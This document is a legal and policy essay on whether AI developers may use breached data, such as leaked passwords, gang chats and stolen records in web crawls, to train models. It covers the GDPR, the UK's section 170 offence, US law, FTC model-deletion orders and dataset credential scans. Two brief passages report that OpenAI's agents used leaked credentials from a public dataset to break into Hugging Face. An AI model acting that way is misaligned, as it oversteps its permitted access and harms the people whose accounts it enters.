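The CNIL recommends four checks for developers who reuse a public dataset, and does not expect them to audit everything the dataset's creator did. CNIL's *AI system development* (2026) calls these checks generally sufficient if the developer also follows its other recommendations. The table applies the four checks to the RockYou list, the Conti gang's leaked chats and a large web crawl that includes some leaked records. The answers are an interpretation, since the CNIL's guidance names none of the three.

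| Check | RockYou list | Conti chats | Web crawl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the description name the source? | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it lists the pages |
| Is it free of an obviously criminal origin, and of any official ban on its use? | No | Probably not | Yes for the crawl, no for the leaked records |
| Is it free of clear doubt about its lawfulness? | No | No | Mostly |
| Is it free of sensitive data and data about offences? | Mostly | No | Almost certainly not |

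RockYou passes the first check because TensorFlow's catalogue describes the list as leaked passwords, but it fails the second for the same reason, since nobody who downloads it there can claim not to know where it came from. Removing the email addresses does not solve this. It might take some of the passwords outside the GDPR, but the CNIL also bars datasets that obviously break other rules, including those against hacking. The crime of concealment also applies whether or not the data is personal. Taken literally, these rules would cover much of the research on password guessing.

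Using the Conti chats raises an additional legal problem because they describe crimes. The GDPR restricts the use of data about criminal offences, and a private organization generally needs a specific law that authorizes that use. A study that helps police follow a ransomware gang's money may therefore face more legal obstacles than a new password cracker, although most people would probably find the study easier to defend.

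The web crawl is the hardest to judge, because the CNIL's rule is about how a dataset was created, and a few stolen records do not make the creation of a whole crawl manifestly unlawful. The CNIL says developers must still investigate further if they receive information that casts doubt on a dataset's lawfulness, especially from people whose data is in it. It also says developers who scrape the web must immediately delete irrelevant data they collected by accident. A developer that hears its crawl contains a clinic's stolen files and does nothing would have trouble defending that under either of these duties.

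A developer that buys data has less excuse for not knowing where it came from, because it can question the seller. The CNIL recommends a contract that states the data's source and the context of its collection. A company such as Vibetech, which gathered data from several breaches, could not truthfully state these without revealing that the data was breached.

CNIL's *AI and GDPR* (2025) states the rule more strictly. It omits the word "manifestly" and says reuse is possible in many cases if the data "was not collected unlawfully". The 2026 summary includes "manifestly" again, so the omission was probably a simplification.

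### A legal basis for using the data

Using a dataset that passes the checks still requires a legal basis, which is one of the six grounds the GDPR allows for using personal data. Breach victims have not given consent, which is one of these grounds. Companies that train AI mostly rely on another, legitimate interests. Under CNIL's *Relying on the legal basis of legitimate interests* (2026), the developer's interest must be lawful, the data must be necessary for it, and the effect on people must not be disproportionate, taking into account what they could reasonably expect.

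A company building a password-strength meter could meet the first condition, because better security is a lawful aim. To meet the second, it would have to explain why no less intrusive method would do. This resembles the necessity test for evaluations, but here it is a legal requirement. The third condition is the hardest to meet. The CNIL says people who talk privately through an online meeting service do not reasonably expect anyone to use their conversations to improve an AI model. People whose messages a hacker stole presumably expect it even less.

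The rules are tighter for sensitive data, such as information about health, political opinions or sexual orientation. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) cites a binding 2023 ruling by the EU's highest court. Under that ruling, if someone collects data in bulk and cannot separate the sensitive items at that point, a single sensitive item is enough to prohibit using the whole set, unless an exception applies. Almost any stolen mailbox or large web crawl would contain such an item.

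One exception covers data that people have clearly made public themselves. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, discusses it in its draft *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes* (2026), published for consultation. A video blogger who talks about an illness may have made that information public, but a patient whose friend posts a photo revealing an illness has not. The same reasoning applies even more strongly when a thief posts a patient's medical file, so breached data does not fall under this exception just because it is "already public".

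### When a model counts as personal data

The GDPR does not apply to anonymous information, so developers have a reason to claim that their trained models are anonymous. Ireland's data protection authority asked the EDPB when that is true, and the EDPB answered in Opinion 28/2024. National authorities should take "utmost account" of the opinion when they investigate, but it does not bind courts.

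The board says that training on personal data does not always produce an anonymous model. A model is anonymous only if the likelihood of getting personal data out of it is insignificant for every person in the training data. This test covers data extracted directly from the parameters and data revealed, even by accident, in answers to users' questions. An authority has to consider all the methods that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to get the data.

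The anonymity test protects each person, so a low average rate of extraction is not enough. A model trained on a stolen hospital database is not anonymous if it can be made to produce one patient's name and diagnosis, even if it retains almost nothing else from the database. A chatbot built to give out particular people's leaked passwords would also fail the test, because it would contain personal data however rarely anyone used it.

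Whether a model counts as anonymous also depends on who can access it. The board expects more resistance to attack from a model that anyone can download than from one that only employees can use. A password meter that runs in every visitor's browser is in the more exposed group. If a website trained the meter on its own users' passwords, the attack that Xu and colleagues demonstrated would be strong evidence against calling the meter anonymous.

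Developers have to supply evidence that their protective measures work. Authorities can look at how they chose sources, what they filtered out, whether they used differential privacy, and how they tested the model. Passing a test shows only that the model resists the kind of attack tested. If an authority cannot confirm from the documents that the measures worked, it can find that the developer has broken its duty to demonstrate compliance, even if nobody has extracted a record from the model.

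### After unlawful training

Suppose a company trains a customer-service chatbot on a stolen mailbox without a legal basis, and the model memorizes some of the emails. The EDPB's opinion covers what happens if the company keeps using the model, supplies it to another business, or makes it anonymous.

If the company keeps using the model, an authority can order the company to delete the unlawfully used data, and the company may then no longer use that data through the chatbot. If the company relies on legitimate interests as its legal basis for running the chatbot, the illegality of the training also counts against it.

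A business that deploys a model developed by another company has to check that the developer did not train it unlawfully. The European Data Protection Board says the business should consider whether the data "originates from a personal data breach", and whether an authority or court has found an infringement. Riskier uses call for a closer check. The EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to declare that they comply with data protection law, but the board does not treat that declaration as conclusive. A bank that licenses a chatbot therefore has a legal reason to ask where the training data came from, and a developer that cannot answer may lose the sale.

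If the company makes the model truly anonymous, the GDPR no longer applies to running it, and the unlawful training does not make its later use unlawful. This looks like a way to launder stolen data, because a password-guessing model that has memorized nobody's password could keep everything it learned from a dump about how people choose passwords.

Authorities can still act against the training itself, which narrows the loophole. They can fine the developer or order it to delete part of the dataset. Where that is not possible, they can order the deletion of the whole dataset, the model or both, if this is proportionate. They may consider how serious the violation was, how many people's data it involved, and whether retraining would be enough. Some countries go further. The EDPB notes that Italian law forbids the use of data processed in violation of data protection rules.

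Still, a developer that nobody investigates keeps the benefit. This makes some sense in a law that protects people's data, since an anonymous model no longer exposes anyone, but it would not satisfy someone who objects to profiting from a theft.

### The research exemption

The GDPR gives scientific research more room than other uses, and research can include work by companies. Draft guidelines from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) list six signs of genuine research: a systematic method, ethical standards, results that others can verify, independence, an aim of adding to society's knowledge and wellbeing, and the potential to contribute something new. Work that has all six can be presumed to be research. This covers the board's example of a start-up that studies bias in generative AI with a university, after an ethics review, and publishes the results, but not a shop that analyzes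 its customers to improve its marketing.

A university group that counts the passwords in a dump and publishes the results would probably qualify if an ethics board had reviewed the study. Many older password papers never mention a board, so it would be harder to show that the research followed ethical standards. A company that adds the same dump to the training data of a commercial chatbot would have trouble showing several of the signs.

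The main advantage of research is that the GDPR presumes it to be compatible with the original purpose of collecting the data. But that does not make the research lawful, and the EDPB says researchers must still check that they have a legal basis. They can often rely on the one that applied to the original collection, but a thief had no legal basis for them to rely on. The presumption also fits breached data awkwardly, because the EDPB's draft describes one organization providing data to another, and a hacked company did not choose to provide anything.

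Researchers can instead rely on their own legitimate interest as the legal basis, and the EDPB gives research significant weight against the interests of the people whose data is used. A public university generally cannot use that basis for its official tasks, so it needs a law that tasks it with research. Researchers also need a separate exception to use sensitive data, such as explicit consent or a national law.

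In Kohno and colleagues' hypothetical hiring case, applicants asked everyone to delete their stolen files. The GDPR lets researchers refuse such a request if deletion would make their study impossible or seriously impair it, and if they have appropriate safeguards. A team looking for racial bias might be able to show that deletion would do this if most of the applicants wanted their files deleted. The team would still need a legal basis for having the files. It also could not keep them indefinitely in case they became useful, because the EDPB says that storing data for unspecified future research is not justified.

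The GDPR has a similar presumption for statistics, but the CNIL reads it as covering only processing whose sole purpose is to produce aggregated figures. A table of common passwords could qualify. Training a model does not qualify just by using statistical techniques.

### What changed in 2026

The EU is revising these rules through the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments the European Commission proposed in November 2025. So far only the part that amends the AI Act is law. According to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*, it entered into force on July 27, 2026, and lets more developers use sensitive data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. That could help a company test its own hiring system, but it does not create a right to use job applications stolen from someone else.

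The changes to the GDPR are still proposals. The Commission wanted the GDPR to say explicitly that companies can rely on legitimate interests to train and run AI. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) reported that a May draft from the Council, where the member states' governments negotiate, deleted this provision. The Council's position, announced on October 21 in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), restored it. Cornelißen's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) notes that the European Parliament will probably not settle its position until February 2027, and that any line could change before the Parliament and the Council agree.

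If the Council's version became law, a developer would still have to weigh its interests against those of the people in the data, who could object to the use, so using a dump would remain hard to justify. The larger change is a new exception for sensitive data, which Cornelißen explains would apply if the developer had not collected that data deliberately. The developer would have to delete any sensitive data it found or, if that was technically impossible, keep it out of the model's answers and away from other companies. The exception would help the developer of a web crawl with a few stray medical records, which the 2023 court ruling seems to prohibit, but not someone who downloaded a clinic's stolen database on purpose.

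White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the Council kept the existing definition of personal data. But according to Cornelißen, the Council also wants a new article on pseudonymized data, in which codes replace names. The article would treat such data as not personal for a recipient who cannot identify the people in it. A developer might try to use this article to justify using a dump without names, but the argument would be weak if the original file was still online.

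### Britain's offence of obtaining or retaining data

Section 170 of the UK's Data Protection Act 2018 creates a criminal offence that closely fits breached data. It is a crime to knowingly or recklessly obtain personal data without the consent of the controller, the organization that decides how and why to use the data, or to keep the data afterwards without the consent of whoever was the controller when it was obtained. The offence applies to individuals as well as companies.

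The consent that matters is the hacked company's. In the Ashley Madison case, that would mean the website and not the people whose affairs it exposed. A user who was happy to take part in a study could not make it legal to hold the whole database, while the company could remove the offence by agreeing to research that its users would hate. (Its agreement would not remove the researcher's other duties under data protection law.)

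Several defences could protect researchers. One applies if obtaining or keeping the data was necessary to prevent or detect crime, which might cover a study of a ransomware gang. Another applies if obtaining or keeping it was justified in the public interest. A third protects people who act intending to publish academic or journalistic work and reasonably believe that the public interest justifies their actions. Someone who studies breached data for a paper could use this third defence, but it would do little for a company that trained a product on the same data without publishing anything about it.

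The offence carries a fine and no prison sentence. In England and Wales, only the data protection regulator can prosecute without the approval of the Director of Public Prosecutions. The Act also makes it an offence to knowingly or recklessly re-identify people in data that a controller has de-identified, unless the controller consents or a defence applies. A researcher who obtained a hospital's leaked coded records and identified the patients could therefore commit a second offence.

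### American law on holding and using stolen data

The United States has no general federal privacy law comparable to the GDPR, but several narrower criminal laws can apply to stolen data, and many of them depend on intent. For example, it is a federal crime to possess 15 or more stolen "access devices", which can include account credentials, with intent to defraud. Someone who counts RockYou passwords for a paper has no such intent. A trade secrets law could be more of a problem for a developer who knowingly trained on stolen source code. It covers people who possess stolen secrets and mean to benefit someone other than the owner, knowing that this will injure the owner.

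The Justice Department's *Legal Considerations when Gathering Online Cyber Threat Intelligence and Purchasing Data from Illicit Sources* (2020) advises security professionals who monitor criminal forums or try to buy back stolen data. A company that buys back its own data is unlikely to be prosecuted for the purchase alone, but it could break the law if the seller is a terrorist group or is under sanctions. If the purchase includes other people's data, the department advises the buyer to set that data aside without using it and to tell the police or the owner.

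A developer who buys breached data and trains on strangers' records is doing nearly the opposite of what the department recommends, although its guidance was not about AI and does not bind courts. The guidance better fits a service that obtains breached data to warn victims, but even then the safest course would be to work with the companies that own the data.

Security researchers also have some protection from the main federal law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The Supreme Court narrowed that law in 2021, as Xiao, Sellars and Scheffler (2025) describe in *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research*. In 2022, the Justice Department announced a policy of not charging good-faith security research under it. The ruling is binding, while the policy only guides federal prosecutors' discretion, and neither gives researchers permission to hold stolen data.

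Xiao and colleagues warn that researchers have paid too little attention to fraud laws. They count logging in with compromised credentials as deception, because the person presents someone else's credentials to the system. Trying a leaked password is therefore legally riskier than studying it, though not every such login is fraud. An evaluator whose agent tries credentials it has found, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face, cannot rely on arguments that researchers developed for reading dumps.

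### Orders to delete models

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has made several companies delete models or algorithms built with wrongly obtained data. In 2019 it ordered Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, to destroy data it had obtained from Facebook users by deception, along with any algorithms derived from that data. The firm had filed for bankruptcy and did not contest the case, so the commission decided it and issued the order.

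Most of the later orders came from settlements. Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, had promised to delete the photos of people who deactivated their accounts, but kept them. In 2021 it agreed to delete the photos and the face-recognition models it had developed with users' pictures. In 2022 the company formerly called Weight Watchers agreed to destroy algorithms built on data its app had collected from children without proper parental consent. Ten years earlier, the FTC had accused RockYou of breaking the same children's privacy law.

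A settlement binds the company that signs it, but no court has decided whether the FTC could have won such an order at trial. These cases show that deleting a model is a practical remedy. They are less helpful as precedents for breached data, because each company obtained the data from the people concerned or through an app that misled them. A developer who downloads a dump has made no promises to the people whose data it contains, and so may not have deceived them.

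The FTC could instead argue that training on the dump was unfair. It would have to show that the practice was likely to cause substantial injury that people could not reasonably avoid, and that the benefits to consumers or competition did not outweigh it. Breach victims can do little to avoid having their data used for training, so the dispute would be about injury. The FTC would have a poor first case against a model that only repeated passwords everyone could already download, and a much stronger one against a model that revealed stolen medical records.

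### The pirated books case

The American case closest to training on breached data is about books. Anthropic downloaded more than seven million pirated copies from online libraries to build its own collection. It also bought millions of printed books, cut off their bindings and scanned them. Authors sued for copyright infringement, and in June 2025 Judge William Alsup of a federal court in California ruled on each step separately.

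Alsup held that training language models on the books and scanning the books Anthropic had bought were both fair use, an exception that allows some copying without permission. He held that downloading pirated copies and keeping them in a permanent library was not fair use, even though Anthropic had used some of them for lawful training. Buying a copy of a book later did not excuse having pirated it, although it might reduce the damages.

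This ruling bound the parties but not other courts. Two days later, in a similar case against Meta, Judge Vince Chhabria of the same court wrote instead that the downloading had to be considered in light of its purpose, which was training. Anthropic settled before trial, so no appeals court reviewed Alsup's decision. It agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of nearly half a million books, and to destroy the pirated files. That amount reflects the risk of much larger damages at trial, not a court's finding about what each book was worth. The settlement received final approval in July 2026.

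Acquiring, keeping and training on breached data are best treated as separate acts, each of which needs its own justification. The GDPR already counts both collecting and storing personal data as processing, and the British offence covers keeping data as well as obtaining it. A developer therefore could not answer a complaint about a stolen mailbox merely by showing that its model never repeats an email.

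The fair use ruling does not extend to breached data. Fair use is a defence to copyright infringement, not to a privacy claim. Copyright may protect a long private letter in a dump, but it does not protect a password, a diagnosis or a home address. Alsup could also compare the pirated copies with books that Anthropic might have bought, whereas a developer cannot simply buy a lawful copy of another person's medical file.

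The authors also had a much easier claim. US law sets minimum damages for each infringed book if its copyright was registered in time, so they did not need to prove how much money each download had cost them. The parties could also match the pirated files against a list of titles. Breach victims often cannot tell whether a developer has their data, and in federal court they have to show a concrete injury, which might be impossible for someone whose password was one of 14 million in a training set.

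The remedy in the Anthropic case would not suit victims of a data breach either. Anthropic had to destroy the pirated files but not the models it had trained, which was reasonable for authors who mainly wanted payment and an end to the copying. But if a model contains a person's diagnosis, deleting the developer's copy of the breached data would leave the more dangerous copy, the model itself, in use.

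## What AI developers and dataset hosts check and disclose

Anthropic knew that the books it downloaded were pirated. A developer whose crawler picked up part of a stolen database can usually say, often truthfully, that it did not know. Whether that is a good excuse depends on how hard the developer tried to find out.

### Degrees of not knowing

A developer that trains on TensorFlow's "rock_you" list uses breached data deliberately. Wilful blindness comes close to deliberate use. Under the US Supreme Court's test in *Global-Tech v. SEB*, a 2011 patent case, a company is wilfully blind if it believes a fact is highly probable and takes deliberate steps to avoid learning it. A developer would meet this test if its engineers thought a cheap set of medical letters very probably came from a hack and its managers told them not to ask the seller.

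A negligent developer may suspect nothing. Its fault is that it skipped checks a careful developer would have made. A developer that made those checks and still missed a stolen file has taken reasonable care, and "we didn't know" is then a fair defence. (It is not a complete legal one, because the GDPR's demand for a legal basis does not depend on what the developer knew.)

How much checking is enough? The American judge Learned Hand proposed a well-known test in 1947. A person is negligent for omitting a precaution if

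B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the loss. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone is about to publish a dataset containing 20,000 working credentials. Each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being abused as a result, at a cost of $50,000 to its owner. The expected loss is $1 million, so a scan that costs $100,000 and would catch most of them is worth doing. If the only effective check cost $50 million, omitting it would not be negligent.

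A developer that trains on trillions of words from the web should expect some of them to come from leaks, though it may not know which ones. It therefore has reason to check its data for leaked material and to remove any file it learns was leaked.

### Working keys in public datasets

Developers have had public notice since at least 2025 that web data can contain working credentials. That year, Truffle Security, a company that sells tools for finding exposed secrets, scanned Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. The news site The Stack reported that the company found 11,908 working keys and passwords in 400 terabytes of the archive.

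*Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of HuggingFace Training Data for Secrets* (Ayrey, 2026) describes a company's mid-2026 scan of every public dataset on Hugging Face, which covered 187 million files totaling 7.6 petabytes. The scan found 221,303 different credentials that still worked in 6,003 datasets, including 8,594 database logins and 349 GitHub tokens. Of those tokens, 223 gave full write access to their owners' code.

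Truffle Security has an interest in reporting large figures, and part of the total is less alarming than it sounds. Many of the databases seemed to belong to tutorials and side projects, and the median size of those using MongoDB, a popular database program, was only 2.8 megabytes. But the largest held 617.7 gigabytes. One credential gave access to 393 gigabytes of personal data, which the company estimates covered roughly 300 million people, or about 3.7% of the world's population.

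Most of these keys meet the definition of breached data because their owners disclosed them unintentionally. The owners left them in public code, on a web page or in a chat, and someone building a dataset collected them. Other people then copied the dataset. One person pasted code containing a Brazilian lending company's Amazon cloud key into a chatbot. The conversation became part of LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chats, and the key then appeared in about 18 mirrored copies. Another key, pasted into a ChatGPT conversation, reached 1,131 public datasets and still worked when it was found. Of the working credentials, 44% were in more than one dataset.

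Ayrey writes that Hugging Face and the dataset authors did not cause the problem, because the secrets had leaked earlier. Truffle Security had said much the same about Common Crawl. This is fair regarding the leaks, since every cloud or database credential that the company could attribute belonged to someone other than the dataset's publisher. But everyone who republished those chats could have scanned them first, and failing to do so is a separate fault.

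An outside company was able to scan every public dataset on Hugging Face, so cost is a poor excuse for a leading AI developer not to scan the datasets it trains on. Now that credentials have been found in Common Crawl, a developer that uses the archive without checking for them does not seem to be taking reasonable care.

Deleting a key from a training set keeps the model from memorizing it from that data, but anyone with another copy can still use it. Only the key's owner or the company that issued it can cancel it, so a developer that finds a working key should report it as well as delete it.

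These findings could unfairly make developers that publish their training data look more careless than those that don't. The Dolma datasets, which the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI publishes, contained 28,110 of the working keys. Outsiders can't run the same scan on the training data of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and that data could be cleaner or much worse.

### Trying strangers' keys

A program can recognize a string that looks like a key, but it usually has to contact the service to check whether the key works. Truffle Security therefore tried strangers' keys. Ayrey says the company used them only to confirm access and read metadata, such as a database's size, and did not read database rows, download files or change anything.

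Checking whether a key works is the easiest part to defend. Without it, the company would have had to send warnings about expired and dummy keys, and people might have ignored the warnings that mattered. The key's owner also stands to benefit, which is not true of most research on breached data. The check still carries the legal risk that Xiao and colleagues describe.

Checking what a key could open needs more justification. For some of the largest Amazon accounts, the company looked at the names of storage folders, which included words such as "customer", "invoice" and "backup". These names help in deciding whom to warn first, but they also make the blog post more striking, which benefits a company that sells scanners. Metadata can be private too, because a folder's name may reveal a client or an unannounced project.

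The estimate of 3.7% of the world's population is the finding that is hardest to reconcile with a promise not to read any records, because a database's size does not show whom it describes. Table names and row counts might have been enough to produce it, but Ayrey left the details for a later post.

A less intrusive method is to send the key to the company that issued it. When GitHub finds access tokens for the cloud service Volcengine in public code, it forwards them to Volcengine, which emails the customer (GitHub, 2024). The issuer can look up its own key without pretending to be the customer. This works only if the issuer cooperates, and the password to a database that a company runs for itself may have no outside issuer. A reasonable rule would be to try a stranger's key only when no issuer will check it, and then to look no further than necessary to find the owner.

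Truffle Security could not write to all 221,303 affected people, so it warned those affected by the most serious findings before publishing and asked service providers to revoke other keys in bulk. It also withheld the names of the datasets, which was sensible given that OpenAI's agents had used credentials from a public dataset to get into Hugging Face.

### Passports and résumés in CommonPool

Personal documents are harder to find than keys because they have no fixed format. DataComp CommonPool, which researchers released in 2023 for training image models, lists 12.8 billion image links and captions from Common Crawl. Users run a program to download the images. In *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) audited a random 0.1% of the dataset, or 12.8 million samples. They used software to read the text in the images, searched that text and the captions for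 signs of personal information, and checked matches by hand.

The personal data found included driver's licenses, passports, US social security numbers, credit cards with names and security codes, and children's birth certificates. It also included a photograph of an unconscious child in a hospital bed, with a caption that gave the child's full name and condition.

Estimating how many real people's résumés a dataset contains takes a lot of work. The researchers' keyword search found 3,770 possible résumés and cover letters, of which 3,634 images could still be downloaded. After they removed illegible and obviously fake ones, 805 remained. They matched 168 of these to a real person's online presence, usually a LinkedIn profile. Multiplying by 1,000 gives about 168,000 for the whole dataset, with a confidence interval of 136,000 to 200,000. They treat this as a lower bound because their search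 missed some résumés and some real people have no public profile.

CommonPool's download program blurs faces by default, though Hong and colleagues estimate that it misses faces in at least 100 million images, most of them small. The curators warned in their documentation that the dataset was "highly likely" to contain sensitive data, so neither they nor anyone who read the warning can claim not to have known about the risk. People have downloaded the DataComp datasets, including CommonPool, more than two million times. The curators say they do not condone using CommonPool to train deployed models, but its license allows commercial use.

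The curators could have checked a sample of the images before release. Hong and colleagues found passports in a sample of one in every thousand images. A sample won't find every passport, but it can show that the filters don't work. No one could expect the curators to look at every image, which would take one person about 400 years at one image a second without stopping.

Hong and colleagues could rarely tell whether a document came from a breach. Many documents were on image-hosting sites, where either the owner or a thief could have uploaded them. The researchers traced one person's military document, which contained a social security number, to a social media account in that person's name. A second copy was on another site, so the document would have stayed online even if that person had deleted the original post.

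A developer that wants to keep stolen identity documents out of its training data therefore has to remove all identity documents. It would lose some images that people posted willingly, but an image model has little need for real passport numbers. Finding a document on the open web also doesn't settle whether a developer may legally use it. California's privacy law exempts "publicly available" information, but Hong and colleagues point out that a leaked database on a forum would not qualify, because nobody lawfully made it available.

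A curator's response to a complaint is a better test of its care than whether it caught everything beforehand. Someone found their own medical records in LAION-5B, an earlier dataset of image links, and asked for their removal. A member of the LAION team replied that the website hosting the images was responsible, because LAION hosted none of them. By then, LAION knew exactly which records were at issue. Only the website could take down the image, but LAION could have deleted its link, which would have kept later users' programs from fetching the records.

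The audit also intruded on people's privacy, because the researchers matched strangers' résumés to their online profiles. Their ethics board did not consider the work human subjects research. The researchers kept the images on a secure server and changed details in their published examples so that nobody could search for the originals. Matching people to profiles helped exclude fake résumés, but the identity documents alone would have shown that the dataset had a serious problem.

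### What developers say about their sources

The EU requires developers to publish a summary of what they trained each general-purpose model on. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) and Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) are fairly recent examples of what leading companies are willing to disclose.

| Subject | OpenAI | Anthropic |
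|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | Names it as a source | Names it as a source |
| Password-protected pages | Did not design its crawler to access them | Its crawler respects password protection |
| Personal information | Filters data to reduce it | Not mentioned |
| Illegal content | Screens for it | Filters and blocks it |
| Piracy sites | Uses a US government list to help exclude them | Not mentioned |
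| Exposed credentials | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Leaked or hacked data | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

These documents don't tell outsiders what either company does when it finds a dump of stolen data in its training data. Either company may still have a rule that it hasn't disclosed. A filter for personal information would remove some stolen records whatever their origin, and either company might treat a stolen database as illegal content. Anthropic's June 2026 report on Claude Fable 5 also mentioned "deduplication and classification", but the classification could be for almost anything.

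The promise to stay out of password-protected pages does little for breach victims, because a hacker has already taken their data and may have posted it where any crawler can reach it.

OpenAI came closer to a relevant rule in a description of its privacy practices, where it wrote that it takes steps to exclude sites that "primarily aggregate personal or sensitive information" (OpenAI, 2025). That should cover a site devoted to publishing data dumps, but not a single stolen file on a general document-sharing site. Both companies list document-sharing sites among the main sources they crawl.

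Software can catch some personal data that a list of bad sites would miss. In 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a small model that finds contact details and passwords in text so that developers can remove them. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Releases Privacy Filter Model to Redact Personal Data* reported that the company uses an adapted version in its own work, including to reduce the data it holds. OpenAI cautioned that the model is not an anonymization tool. If OpenAI runs the model on training text, the model could remove a leaked password without anyone having to establish that the password was leaked.

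Crawler rules also do not cover data that users provide. OpenAI says it may train on conversations from products such as ChatGPT, subject to users' settings, and Anthropic says it may use chats if users allow it. A user who pastes a stolen customer list into a chat can agree to share the chat, but cannot consent on the customers' behalf. OpenAI says it filters personal information from this data too.

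To keep out breached data, a developer could adapt OpenAI's approach to piracy, which uses a published list of sites that repeatedly infringe copyright as one signal for excluding data. The developer could keep a similar list of forums and extortion sites that publish stolen files, and search its training data for samples of well-known dumps. It could also state its rule on breached data in plain words. Adobe already forbids users of its services to post "information obtained from hacked sources" about other people without their consent, although that rule covers what users publish, not what Adobe trains on.

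### What Hugging Face checks

According to Hugging Face's *Secrets Scanning* page, the company scans every upload for exposed keys with TruffleHog, a tool from Truffle Security. If TruffleHog confirms that a key works, Hugging Face emails the uploader, who can opt out. Ayrey says Hugging Face also automatically cancels its own access tokens when organizations with Enterprise accounts expose them publicly.

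Ayrey says 221,303 credentials still worked because many people ignore the emails. A more basic problem is that the email often goes to the wrong person. Someone who uploads a copy of a large code collection can delete the file but cannot cancel a stranger's Amazon key. Hugging Face has already confirmed that the key works, so it could forward the key to the issuer, as GitHub does, which would help even if the uploader never opened the email.

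According to its *2024 Security Feature Highlights*, Hugging Face puts a public notice on a repository that contains a malicious file, but sends only an email about a secret. Keeping quiet about a working key makes sense, because thieves could use a public notice to find it. But developers who download the dataset get no warning and have to scan it themselves.

Hugging Face's content policy prohibits some dumps of breached data. ConductAtlas' *Restricted Content Categories Including Minor Safety and Privacy* quotes a rule against publishing other people's private information, such as a physical or email address, without their explicit permission. A dump that pairs passwords with email addresses clearly breaks this rule, but a plain list of passwords might not. Hugging Face can remove content or suspend an account.

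Victims who report a dump of breached data can expose themselves further. Hugging Face's *Moderation* page explains that reporting a repository opens a public discussion. A person who writes there that a file contains their medical history reveals to every reader that the record is real and whose it is. Copyright owners can send takedown notices by email, and people with privacy complaints have a stronger case for a private channel like that.

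*Experimenting with Automatic PII Detection on the Hub using Presidio* (Hugging Face, 2024) describes a trial of automatic reports on datasets, which Hugging Face began after noticing that many datasets contained undocumented private information. Hong and colleagues used the same tool, Presidio, on CommonPool, and many of its detections were false. Presidio can help a person decide what to inspect, but a host that deleted everything it flagged would remove a lot of harmless data.

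A smaller host can vet datasets more strictly. The University of Florida keeps a collection of AI datasets for its researchers and accepts one with identifiable personal information only if it meets three criteria, including one on informed consent and privacy. Few breached datasets that contain names could meet all three. A site where anyone can upload cannot examine each dataset this way, but it could ask uploaders where their data came from and whether any of it was leaked. A false answer would give the site a clear reason to remove the dataset.

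### Would disclosure laws expose breached data?

The EU's AI Act has required training summaries for new models since August 2, 2025, and regulators have been able to enforce the rule since August 2, 2026. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The law firm Slaughter and May notes that a company could be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover.

Developers were slow to publish summaries of their training content. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, searched exhaustively and found only five summaries by January 12, 2026, none from a major provider. Their later count, on the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* page, was 80, with 46 models apparently still missing one. They grade each summary for transparency and for usefulness to people who want to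 enforce their rights. The best grades went to smaller developers such as the French company Pleias. OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra got C+ and D+, Google's for Gemini 3 Pro got C+ and C, and Anthropic's for Claude Opus 5 and Meta's for Muse Spark each got C and D+. Among open models, Mistral Large 3 got two Cs and DeepSeek-V4 got two D+s.

Even a well-written summary of training data could omit breached data. The EU's template has sections for public datasets, private datasets, crawled pages, user data and synthetic data, and one on removing illegal content, but it has no question about whether any data came from a breach. Developers also only have to name public datasets that are large, and breached datasets can be small. At four tokens per password, RockYou's 14.3 million distinct passwords come to about 57 million tokens, less than 0.001% of the more than ten trillion on which OpenAI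 trained GPT-6 Astra.

Developers are also supposed to list the websites they crawled most. According to PYMNTS, a business news site, the list should cover the top 10% of domain names by amount of data, or 5% for smaller companies. In that part of their summaries, OpenAI and Anthropic describe kinds of website without naming any. A full list would be more useful, but it might omit a forum that hosts only a few dumps. It might include a document-sharing site, but readers couldn't tell from the site's name that some of its documents were stolen.

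The rule was mainly meant for other purposes. The European Commission's *General FAQ* gives copyright holders as its example of the people a summary should help. A novelist can search a list of websites for one that pirates novels, but a patient whose clinic was hacked may not know where the thief posted the files.

Developers can best help outsiders check their data by disclosing the exact name and version of each dataset. Anyone can then examine the public ones, as Truffle Security did with Common Crawl. Naming "Common Crawl" is a start, but the archive has many editions. Anthropic's reference to specialized datasets on "platforms like GitHub and HuggingFace" is too vague to check.

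California's training-data law, AB 2013, took effect in January 2026. It requires developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their datasets, including the sources or owners, whether the developer bought or licensed the datasets, when it collected the data, and whether the datasets contain personal information. The law uses the definition of personal information in California's privacy act. Hong and colleagues read that act to mean that a developer could not leave a leaked database out of this disclosure on the ground that it was publicly available.

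Any developer that trains on a large web crawl can truthfully say that its data includes personal information, so that answer does not distinguish a company that removes stolen medical files from one that has never looked for them. Lawmakers could learn more by asking developers how they search for breached data, what they found, and what they did with it, because a developer that had never searched would have to admit it or lie.
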